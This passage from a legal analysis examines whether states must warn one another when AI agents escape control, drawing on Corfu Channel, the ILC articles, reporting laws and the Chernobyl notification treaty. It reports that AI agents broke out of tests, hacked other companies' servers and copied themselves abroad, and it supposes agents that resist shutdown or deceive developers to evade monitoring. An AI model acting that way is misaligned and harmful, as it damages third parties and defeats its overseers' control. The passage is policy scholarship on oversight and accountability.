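Lawyers often argue about whether due diligence is a principle, an obligation or only a standard. Coco and Dias think the label matters less than what states have to do. In their view, international law contains a "patchwork" of duties to protect others, each requiring reasonable care. Two of these duties apply generally, the territory principle and the *no-harm principle*. The no-harm principle is the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, and they think it underlies the ILC articles.

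| | Territory principle | No-harm principle |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Acts contrary to another state's rights | Significant harm to persons, property or the environment, even from lawful activity |
| Starts to apply when | The state knows or should know of the act | A risk of harm exists |
| Minimum seriousness | None | More than detectable harm |
| A breach occurs when | The act takes place | The harm occurs and the state of origin fails to compensate for it |

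Other duties come from the law of armed conflict and human rights law. For example, a state must take steps to ensure that private entities under its authority, including companies that supply military AI, respect the law of armed conflict.

The two general duties overlap only partly, so an affected state can sometimes rely on one when the other does not apply. If a lawful test run goes wrong and causes a blackout, the state can rely on the no-harm principle without showing that anyone violated its rights. The territory principle does not require physical harm, so the state can rely on it if an agent only tampers with election records. But as Coco and Dias describe the duties, a government would breach neither by keeping quiet about an escape that turned out to be harmless.

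Coco and Dias acknowledge that the ILC articles cover only physical effects, but argue that the customary no-harm principle is wider. They note that it arose partly from disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They also quote Quentin-Baxter, the ILC's first rapporteur on the subject, who said in 1983 that he had never meant to limit it to ecology. They cite anxiety about nuclear damage, the cost of relocating people, and revenue lost when a boundary is drawn as evidence that states have recognized non-physical harm. They conclude that a state can be liable when somebody on its territory uses AI to take private data from another country.

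The examples Coco and Dias give show that a state may have to answer for more than damage to objects, but none involves harm that was non-physical from beginning to end, as data theft is. Anxiety about radiation and the cost of moving people away from it are not physical injuries, but they have a physical cause. Lost revenue from a boundary does not result from a hazardous activity. The sentence they quote from Quentin-Baxter is also still about "physical uses of territory".

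The argument that these duties cover software has better support when computers stop working. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, contains a clause on preventing electrical equipment from disrupting telecommunications installations in other member states. Its drafters had electrical interference in mind, not software, but they treated disruption as harm even if the installation was undamaged.

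The British lawyer Neil McDonald argued against a general duty in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019). McDonald held that due diligence is part of particular rules and not an obligation in its own right, so a state has to exercise it only where one of those rules applies. Coco and Dias agree that due diligence is a standard and not a free-standing duty. The disagreement is over whether the territory and no-harm principles are broad enough to apply to every new subject. If they are, the patchwork of duties already covers AI, but otherwise the existing duties about rivers, ships and soldiers do not create one about software.

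Eric Jensen and Sean Watts raised a more practical objection in a 2017 article, *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*. A state that suffers a breach of international law may respond with *countermeasures*, acts that would otherwise be unlawful. If failing to stop private hackers is a breach, victims gain a legal reason to retaliate against the country the hackers worked from, and the dispute may escalate. The same could happen after an AI escape. This is a good reason to define the duty carefully, but it is a weaker objection to a duty to warn, because a government can usually give a warning easily.

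### What governments have said

According to Coco and Dias, Finland, France and the Netherlands have referred to due diligence in cyberspace as both a principle and an obligation. Japan said in 2021 that a state may be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence even when nobody can attribute the operation to any government. This position would suit AI incidents well. In 2024 the African Union and the European Union, which together have roughly 80 member states, each adopted a common position that includes a due diligence obligation.

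Other governments regard it as voluntary. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, puts Britain, Canada and Israel in this group. Their reasons differ:

- **Britain** said in 2021 that states should take reasonable steps against harmful activity on their territory. But because states had described this as a non-binding norm, it concluded that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace.
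- **Israel** set out its view in a speech by Roy Schöndorf, then deputy attorney general, in December 2020. Schöndorf warned against transferring rules from other fields, such as environmental law, and saw only voluntary cooperation, for example between national computer emergency teams.
- **The United States** went further in 2021. It had not identified the practice and *opinio juris* needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation under international law.

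The British position is slightly awkward, since Britain won *Corfu Channel* by relying on the rule that it now hesitates to apply to computers. Britain also accepted that the bans on force and intervention apply in cyberspace without waiting for separate state practice there. The main question in the debate is whether a general rule extends to a new technology automatically or only after states show that they accept this.

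An article in Just Security argues that existing rules extend automatically to new technology, an approach it calls "evolutionary interpretation". It cites the International Court of Justice, which has held that the ban on force and the law of armed conflict apply to all weapons, regardless of the technology. This is the better view where the general rule is settled, as the territory principle has been since 1949. The wording of that principle does not depend on any technology. The no-harm principle is less secure outside environmental law, so it is more reasonable to demand new state practice before applying it there.

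Whether a new customary rule exists depends on which states support it as well as how many. In *North Sea Continental Shelf*, the court said that the practice behind such a rule should include the states whose interests are specially affected. The United States is clearly one of these states for uncontrolled AI activity, because American companies are behind most of the known incidents. American opposition is therefore a serious obstacle if a new rule is needed, but if the old rule already applies, the United States would have to show that software is an exception.

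### Rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual

The Tallinn Manual rejects the argument that due diligence was not yet binding in cyberspace. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect the rights of other states and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires it to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

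The experts agreed that the consequences can be non-physical. Serious damage to a country's economy could be enough, so their version of the duty covers some harms that the ILC articles exclude. But "serious" is a higher threshold than the ILC's "significant", and a few stolen passwords would not meet it. The experts also declined to require states to monitor their networks or take general precautions. Okwori disagrees and argues that monitoring is the most important step toward preventing cyber harm.

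Neither rule mentions a warning, so a state would have to give one only if it counts as a feasible measure. The argument that it does is strongest when the state of origin cannot stop the agent itself, perhaps because the agent has copied itself abroad, but the affected state could still block it. If the state of origin can end the operation by having the company switch off a server, it could claim to have done everything Rule 7 requires without telling anyone. The manual is also only the opinion of its authors, and governments are free to reject it.

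### Why UN norm 13(c) has the victim give the warning

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven voluntary norms for the use of information technology. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts carried out with such technology. A second group, with experts from 25 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, explained in 2021 how the norm should work.

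When a state learns of such an act, or another state notifies it in good faith, it should take reasonable steps to investigate and end the act. The affected state should notify the state the activity is coming from. That state should acknowledge the notification, which does not imply agreement with its contents, and help establish what happened. The group added that receiving a notification does not make a state responsible, and that states are not expected to monitor all activity on their territory.

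The environmental treaties have the state where an accident happens warn the states it may affect. When a chemical plant explodes, its operators and their government usually know first, and people downstream may have hours or days before the poison arrives. Hackers, by contrast, try to hide from the country they work in, and may pass through servers in several countries whose governments have no idea that anything is wrong. The victim sees the damage, so it makes sense for the victim to raise the alarm.

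AI incidents do not fit either pattern well. In the Hugging Face breach, the victim noticed first, as norm 13(c) assumes, but it could not have told its government which state to notify. If a similar breach crossed borders, the affected state would know that something was wrong, but a company in the state of origin would have the information about the source. A rule under which only the victim gives notice would therefore fail when it is most needed.

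Norm 13(c) does not forbid the state of origin from volunteering information, and an affected state could invoke it to request information. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, argues that the UN norms apply to AI agents because agents that act online are part of the same technological environment. Norm 13(c)'s wording is still a poor fit, because it refers to "internationally wrongful acts", and an agent that escapes from a company's test may not have committed one on any government's behalf.

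The existence of a voluntary norm is weak evidence that no binding duty exists, although some governments rely on it. Governments can agree on voluntary guidance about a subject that the law already covers, and often do when they disagree about what the law requires. A separate UN report in 2021, negotiated among all interested member states, stressed that the norms do not replace or alter states' binding obligations.

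### Arguments for extending the duties to AI

Writers on AI disagree about whether existing law is sufficient. A Partnership on AI paper says international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow agents to be developed and deployed, whether the harm comes from misuse or from a malfunction. It also identifies the main weakness, that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, while agents may behave unpredictably. The ILC commentary partly addresses this by judging risk according to what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. A government therefore does not have to predict which server an agent will attack if it was foreseeable that agents would attack something.

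In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty under the right to life to regulate AI now because it could cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against irreversible harm.

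The most doubtful part of this argument is the legal status of the precautionary principle. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only a trend toward making precaution part of customary law, and the International Court of Justice has not declared it a binding general principle. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, their conclusion concerns regulation, and a government could pass strict safety laws and still fail to warn its neighbors when an agent escaped. Their argument helps most with extreme dangers, because a state cannot reasonably wait for proof before warning others of possible irreversible harm. The ILC articles already cover disasters of low probability.

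Sayapin goes further and wants to change the basis of the law. International law relies on identifying a person or state that did something wrong, but Sayapin argues that harm from AI often emerges from the interaction of many systems that nobody fully controls. Sayapin would therefore make due diligence a continuous duty to look for risks and reduce them, and make sharing information, which is often optional today, a primary obligation of states. The duty would then no longer depend on a particular harmful act, which would solve many of the problems with software. But this is a proposed reform, and it would hardly be necessary if states already had to share such information.

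In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (September 2026), Koh and Walton called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to warnings from the leaders of technology companies. Harold Koh once had to defend American positions on international law as the US State Department's chief lawyer. New rules would be the surest way to remove doubts about whether states' duties cover software. Under the existing rules, the warnings are further evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

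### The best rule for each kind of harm

An affected state that wanted to show that it should have received a warning would have to choose its argument according to the damage.

| Harm | Strongest basis | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries or physical damage, such as a failed power grid | No-harm principle and the ILC articles | Software may lack a "physical quality" |
| Disrupted government services | Territory principle | Some states deny that sovereignty is a separate rule |
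| Computers that stop working | Territory principle | No agreed threshold for loss of function |
| Severe financial loss | Territory principle, as the Tallinn experts read it | The loss must affect a right of the state, not only its companies |
| Copied data or stolen passwords | Territory principle, on the French and African Union view of sovereignty | Many states would see no violation of their rights |

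The legal basis is strongest for physical harm because both general duties apply to it, and *Corfu Channel*'s humanity principle supports them when lives are at risk. The ILC articles also expressly require an emergency warning, whereas under the territory principle that duty must be inferred, as it was for Albania.

When an AI agent copies data, whether one state must warn another may depend on the two countries involved. If an agent in France broke into a company in Kenya, both governments would struggle to deny that the intrusion affected a legal right, because each has endorsed a broad view of sovereignty. If the agent came from the United States and the company was British, neither government's stated position would give the other a clear right to a warning.

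## What a government must know before the duty begins

A state must warn another about a danger only if the danger is serious enough and the state knows, or perhaps should have known, about it. For AI, knowledge is usually the harder condition to prove. A private company's engineers tend to be the first to find out that an agent has escaped, and their knowledge does not automatically count as their government's.

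### How the court inferred that Albania knew

In *Corfu Channel*, Britain had no direct proof that the Albanian government knew about the minefield, so it argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing. The International Court of Justice (1949) held that the presence of mines in Albanian waters did not prove that Albania knew, or ought to have known, that they were there or who had laid them. It also did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But other states could ask Albania for an explanation, and Albania could not simply reply that it knew nothing.

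Control of territory did affect how Britain could prove its case. A state has exclusive control within its borders, so a foreign victim often cannot collect direct evidence there. The court therefore let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

Some of that evidence concerned Albania's behavior. Albania had watched the channel closely since May 1946, when a coastal battery fired toward two British cruisers. An officer who had temporarily commanded the coastal defenses testified that lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the British sweep in November, Albania complained to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the mines, although laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Nor did it investigate the explosions, though Greece immediately set up a commission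 to do so. The court thought this conduct would make sense if Albania had known about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

The rest of the evidence concerned what the lookouts could have seen. The court's experts estimated that the minelayers spent two to two and a half hours in the area, and the nearest mine was 500 meters from the coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts tested visibility from the lookout post at St. George's Monastery with a small, blacked-out motor ship. Observers heard its engine from 1,800 meters away and saw the ship clearly. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government's knowledge.

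### Evidence that a government knew about an escaped agent

An affected state would have much the same difficulty as Britain, because most records of what an AI agent did are on computers in the state of origin. The simplest evidence that the government there knew would be a report to a regulator. If a company told a regulator on Monday that an agent had escaped, the government knew on Monday, even if the regulator never told the foreign ministry.

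Cloud records, such as logs of which customer's program contacted which server, are weaker evidence. The lookouts at the monastery worked for Albania, but the people who could have seen the activity in these logs usually work for a cloud company. A court could infer that the government knew if one of its agencies had access to the logs or received alerts from them, but not merely because the logs existed.

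A government's intelligence agencies may find out about an escape before anyone else, and they are unlikely to hand over the proof. The affected state would then have to use the government's behavior as evidence of what it knew, as Britain did. If a government told all its ministries to change their passwords two days before a foreign bank found an agent in the bank's network, that would suggest the government knew about the escape. Failing to investigate after the incident became public would also count against it.

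A court could repeat the visibility test by running a similar agent under the monitoring tools the government had at the time, but only if the original logs survived. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data AI developers must preserve. Such a rule would help an affected state as well as a regulator.

A minelayer had to work for hours within sight of the shore, but an agent's internet traffic can look like that of millions of ordinary programs. Someone could usually launch an agent without the government noticing, so the *Corfu Channel* inference will probably work only where the government had a specific source of information.

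### Whether it is enough that a government should have known

*Constructive knowledge* is what a state should have known in the circumstances, whether or not it did. In *Corfu Channel*, the court did not have to decide whether constructive knowledge was enough, because it found that Albania actually knew. Judge Alejandro Álvarez went further in a separate opinion, writing that a state has a duty to know about harmful acts in any part of its territory where it has local authorities.

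Later authorities mostly accept constructive knowledge. In 2007, the International Court of Justice held in a case between Bosnia and Serbia that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. The Tallinn Manual takes a similar view of cyber operations.

Constructive knowledge fits a duty to prevent harm better than a duty to warn, because a government cannot pass on information it does not have. The International Law Commission explained that "without delay" in Article 17, its rule on emergencies, means immediately upon learning of the emergency. That wording suggests that the duty to warn requires actual knowledge. But under Article 3, on prevention, states have a continuing duty to identify activities that might cause significant harm abroad. A government that misses an escape it should have noticed has therefore failed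 mainly to be vigilant, and the missing warning results from that failure. The affected state could still claim compensation for harm that a timely warning would have prevented.

Constructive knowledge is easiest to establish when someone has already alerted the government. Suppose Vietnam tells South Korea that an AI agent is attacking a Vietnamese hospital from a Korean company's servers, and no South Korean official contacts the company. A week later, South Korea could hardly argue that it did not know. The case for constructive knowledge would be much weaker if Vietnam had sent no warning and the only clue was an unusual pattern in the company's traffic.

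### How serious the danger must be

Article 2 of the ILC prevention articles covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. A very low probability of merely significant harm falls outside it, because the commission did not want the duties to apply to virtually every activity. The commission also accepted that what counts as significant can change as knowledge grows or people come to value something more. A leak of health records, for example, might be considered more significant today than when few people worried about digital privacy.

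An AI agent that copies itself and resists shutdown could create a reportable risk of disastrous harm before it has hurt anyone. But nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of that harm, so two competent governments could disagree about whether Article 2 covers the same escape.

Article 17 requires an *emergency* as well as a risk. The prevention articles do not define the word, but the commentary mentions the seriousness of the harm and the suddenness of the event. An event can be sudden even if a storm forecast or early warning system predicts it. The commission modeled the rule on Article 28 of the 1997 Watercourses Convention, which defines an emergency as a situation that causes, or imminently threatens to cause, serious harm and that results suddenly from natural causes or human conduct.

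"Serious" is a higher threshold than "significant", so a risk can fall under Article 2 without being an emergency. Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks have their own reporting thresholds, but no treaty sets one for AI.

### Contained escapes, closed breaches and running copies

Suppose that the prevention articles apply to software and an AI agent escapes during a test at a South Korean company. In the mildest case, it leaves its test environment and explores the company's network for an hour before engineers shut it down. It makes no copies and touches nothing abroad. Even if the company tells the government everything, South Korea has no emergency to report because the danger is over.

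The escape may still show that the test was riskier than expected. South Korea would then have to assess that risk before the company repeated the test, and might have to notify other states under the rules on planned activities. This notice could be the most useful kind because it would come before testing resumed. In July, OpenAI resumed testing after a security incident, and its agents broke into Hugging Face days later.

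In a second case, the agent breaks into a Vietnamese hospital's server, and the company shuts the agent down before telling South Korea. Whether an emergency remains depends on what the agent left behind. Stolen passwords or a hidden way back into the server would still work until somebody disabled them. If either could expose patients to serious harm, South Korea should warn Vietnam at once, even though the agent has been shut down.

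If the company can show that the agent took nothing and left nothing behind, Article 17 probably requires no warning. Vietnam could still ask for an explanation, and under *Corfu Channel* South Korea could not simply reply that it did not know the circumstances.

The clearest emergency is one in which the agent has copied itself to servers abroad, the copies are still running and threaten further harm, and the company cannot stop all of them. South Korea would have to warn the states likely to be affected as soon as it learned of the copies, even if it did not know what they would do next. It might not know which states those were either, but the commission accepted that one activity can threaten several. Any country that discovers a copy on its territory would also become a state of origin with a duty to warn others.

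### When a company knows but its government does not

What a private company's employees know is not normally the state's knowledge, just as the company's acts are not normally acts of the state. When OpenAI's investigators traced the Hugging Face breach to their own agents, that alone did not mean the US government knew. Laws that require companies to report incidents therefore largely determine when the duty between states begins.

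If a company told only a regional authority, the state would probably still count as knowing. International law treats regional authorities as organs of the state, so the US federal government would have difficulty arguing that it knew nothing because the company had told only California.

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

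| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
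| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities |

The EU defines a serious incident by its results, which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticized many of these terms as vague. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. A voluntary EU code of practice is more precise. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical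 infrastructure.

The Commission has also tried to make reporting less risky for companies. Under its template for Article 55 reports, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

A separate rule in the AI Act, Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in medical devices or hiring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting under this rule as an early warning system for authorities. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadlines start once a company knows of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The company may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. A similar rule would suit governments, because a state that waited for certainty might warn its neighbors only after the harm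 had occurred.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside tests designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

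These definitions fit the duty between states poorly. Copies running abroad are the clearest emergency under Article 17, but a Californian company might not have to report them until someone was hurt. The United States could then owe other countries an urgent warning about an escape that no American law required anyone to report to it. The deadlines are also long. Even the stricter American laws allow companies three days, while the copies in Air and colleagues' experiment reached a fourth country in under three hours.

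### How the reporting laws worked in 2026

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition shared by the three states' laws. Only California's law has taken effect, so in 2026 American authorities could not count on learning of a break-in through any of the three.

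OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the duty remains unclear because the breach led to none of the harms in the Act's definition. Fischer and Presta have the better argument on the Act's wording. The Commission's guidelines support Bastians and Herbosch, but companies are not legally required to follow those guidelines.

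Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026) describes two other OpenAI incidents that did not lead to a formal report. The first was the hijacking of the German website, and the second involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly.

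The missing report about the German website matters most for the duty between states, because the agents belonged to an American company and the victim was in another country. A report to the AI Office could have led to a warning to the German authorities without any action by the United States.

Other companies were also slow to disclose incidents. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta list this case alongside OpenAI's month-long delay in telling Australia that its Medicare portal had been breached.

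The AI Office gained enforcement powers on August 2 and is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the office wants to know whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

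The investigation will test whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agents reached another company's servers. But the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials, not accidents.

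If the Commission wins this argument, a European regulator may regularly learn about an American company's escaped agent before any American agency does. This would help if the victim were in Germany, because the report would go straight to the affected side. If the victim were in Brazil, the EU would be a third party, and the United States could still say that nobody had told it.

### Governments that prefer not to look

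Albania's watch over its coast helped Britain win the Corfu Channel case, because without it the court would have had much less reason to infer that Albania knew about the mines. A government that wants to avoid duties to other countries might therefore conclude that it should not require reports from AI companies, inspect cloud logs or ask many questions.

The usual reply is that due diligence requires a state to have some means of detecting danger. The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 supports this. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and Britain, which was neutral, failed to stop it from sailing. The United States argued that due diligence meant "active vigilance" in proportion to what was at stake, while Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The International Law Commission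 thought the American definition seemed to have persuaded the tribunal, which criticized Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

By that reasoning, a government could not excuse its ignorance by pointing to the high threshold in its own reporting law. This is awkward for the United States, which argued for active vigilance in 1872 but said in 2021 that it had not found enough evidence of a general due diligence obligation. The precedent is limited, though, because it concerned neutrality in wartime and the tribunal applied rules that the two countries had agreed on for the dispute.

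The commission's other example is closer to AI because it involved a private company in peacetime. In 1986, a fire at a warehouse of the Swiss company Sandoz sent chemicals into the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to exercise due diligence because it had not adequately regulated its pharmaceutical industry.

Neither the UN group of experts nor the Tallinn experts expected states to monitor everything. But requiring a few companies to report escapes is far less intrusive than monitoring the internet, and the EU already requires reports of serious incidents. A rich country that hosts leading AI laboratories would struggle to explain why it could not require such reports too. It is reasonable to expect less of a poor country whose only connection to an escape is a data center that a foreign company rents.

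Better reporting laws would make government ignorance less common and harder to excuse. GovAI recommends that these laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends developing more reliable ways to identify whose agent caused an incident, and testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. If companies had to report near misses, a government would learn of a contained escape while it could still stop the company from repeating the test.

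A reporting law fails if the company has not noticed the escape. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm about a week after its agents first got into Hugging Face accounts. Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. European Commission officials said on July 31 that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). A government that requires reports should therefore require monitoring too.

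## What a warning must contain, who receives it and how fast

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident almost 68 hours later, after Swedish scientists had worked out that a reactor had failed, probably in the Soviet Union. Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Early Notification Convention. Few treaties describe in such detail what one state must tell another in an emergency, so it is the obvious model for a warning about uncontrolled AI activity.

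### How Sweden found out about Chernobyl

Radioactive air reached Sweden on Sunday, April 27, and radiation levels began to rise at some of the country's automatic measuring stations. The authorities learned of it only on Monday morning, after workers set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm. Engineers there first suspected their own reactors. According to Time, they searched for a leak, found none, then tested about 600 workers and found that their clothes gave off far too much radiation.

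Finding the likely source took another three hours, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The institute heard about Forsmark at around 10 a.m. Soon after 12:15, defense researchers analyzed an air sample from Stockholm, and the mixture of radioactive substances showed that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. Weather data showed that the air had passed over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. The institute had these results at about 1 p.m., roughly six hours before the Soviet announcement. Sweden could work this quickly because it already had a network of air samplers for checking compliance with nuclear test bans.

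Before the Soviet Union announced the accident, Scandinavian officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and Moscow denied that anything was wrong. A newsreader finally read a four-sentence statement on Soviet television, reporting that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, work on the consequences had begun, the victims were receiving help, and the government had set up a commission. The statement did not give the time of the explosion, the amount of radioactive material or the direction it was drifting.

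The Soviet government knew about the accident by Sunday afternoon, when it began evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat. It also kept its own citizens uninformed. A teacher in Kiev told UPI (1986) that most people had not known about the accident until the television news reported it.

### Which accidents states must report

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect on October 27, 1986, a month after its adoption. Under Article 1, a state must report an accident that meets all of these conditions:

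- It involves a reactor, a fuel or waste facility, or another listed activity of the state itself or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control.
- Radioactive material is escaping or is likely to escape.
- The material has crossed or may cross an international border.
- The release could be significant for radiological safety in another state.

A government has this duty even if a private company ran the plant. A treaty on AI would need the same rule, since private companies were behind most of the known incidents of 2026. The duty can also arise before the material crosses the border or hurts anybody. But the convention gives no figure for what is "significant", and the state where the accident happened judges this first, usually before anyone else has the data.

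The list of activities leaves out nuclear weapons and weapons tests. Article 3 allows states to report such accidents but does not require it. The Dutch government's treaty record, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, includes the statements governments made when they joined, and several governments complained about this gap. India called the convention defective for treating states with nuclear weapons differently. It ratified anyway because China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had promised to report all accidents voluntarily. Britain repeated its promise in writing when it ratified. Italy complained separately that states should have to report every accident, even one with purely domestic consequences.

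Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI and would probably insist on a similar gap in any AI treaty. A public promise like Britain's would then be the realistic substitute. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that a state's public promise can bind it if the state intended to be bound. That intention would be hard to show for a promise that the governments described as voluntary.

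### Whom to notify and what to send

Article 2 requires the state of origin to send two messages. The first must go "forthwith" to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and to every state that the accident affects or may affect, and must give the type, time and place of the accident. The second must follow "promptly" with the details that other states need to protect people. The state of origin can send both directly or through the IAEA, which immediately forwards the first message to the convention's parties, its own member states and any other state at risk.

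Splitting the warning in two is sensible because a government rarely understands an accident in its first hours. Article 5 lists eight kinds of data for the second message, but a state has to send only what it has and must add to it as the situation develops, so not knowing the cause doesn't justify waiting. The drafters could have set a deadline in hours but instead used "forthwith" and "promptly", which have no fixed meaning, so a government accused of delay can always argue that it could not have acted sooner.

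Article 7 of the convention requires each party to name a point of contact that can send and receive warnings at any hour, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date. Ukraine used this system on February 24, 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion. Its nuclear regulator, the authority Ukraine had named under the convention, told the IAEA about martial law and an alert at Chernobyl without waiting for a release of radioactive material (IAEA, 2023). Article 6 also requires a state to answer affected states' questions, which is a form of consultation.

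The convention has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Four of them are international organizations. The rest are states, including 31 with working nuclear power plants and every nuclear-armed state except North Korea, which signed in 1986 but never ratified.

Enforcement is much weaker than membership suggests. If two parties cannot settle a dispute within a year, Article 11 lets either of them take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of this provision when it joins, as the United States, Russia, China, France and India did. A neighbor that received no warning from one of these countries could complain, but could not use the convention to take that country to court.

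### The ruthenium cloud that nobody reported

In late September and early October 2017, measuring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that is not normally present in the air. *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from the French nuclear safety authority (ASN), reports that at least fourteen European countries detected it. The IAEA asked all its members for measurements and collected about 400, the highest of which came from Romania. Since the samples contained no other artificial radioactive substances, ASN ruled out a reactor accident and suspected a plant that reprocesses used fuel or makes radioactive sources.

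Computer simulations pointed to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak reprocessing plant is. A study described in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* concluded that Mayak was the most likely source. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, denied this, pointing out that very high readings came from Romania and Slovakia, about 3,000 kilometers away. It also calculated that nobody could have received more than a tiny fraction of the permitted annual dose. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) measured the stable isotopes of ruthenium in air filters and found them consistent with a civilian source.

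*2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, an account by ENSREG, the European regulators' joint group, describes an international commission set up by a Russian institute. The commission met twice in early 2018 and reached no joint conclusion. The regulators asked to take measurements on site to settle the matter but did not get permission. No state ever told the IAEA that the cloud came from its territory.

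The convention may not have required such a report, although the French authority said it did. The same authority found that the cloud had no consequences for health or the environment in the countries that detected it, so a state of origin could argue that the release had no radiological significance for anyone else. But the convention covers releases that "could" be significant, and whoever was in charge may not have known at first how much had escaped. According to the French notice, food within a few tens of kilometers of the source may also have exceeded European limits. A cautious government would have reported the release under Article 2, and one that thought it too small could still have reported it voluntarily under Article 3.

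The same argument would come up after many AI incidents. Suppose an agent steals passwords in ten countries and the company cancels them before anyone misuses them. The state of origin could call the incident insignificant, and the other states would struggle to disagree because they would not know what the agent had taken. A duty to give warning only of significant incidents works badly if the only state able to judge their significance has a reason to keep quiet.

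### Who reports for the Zaporizhzhia plant

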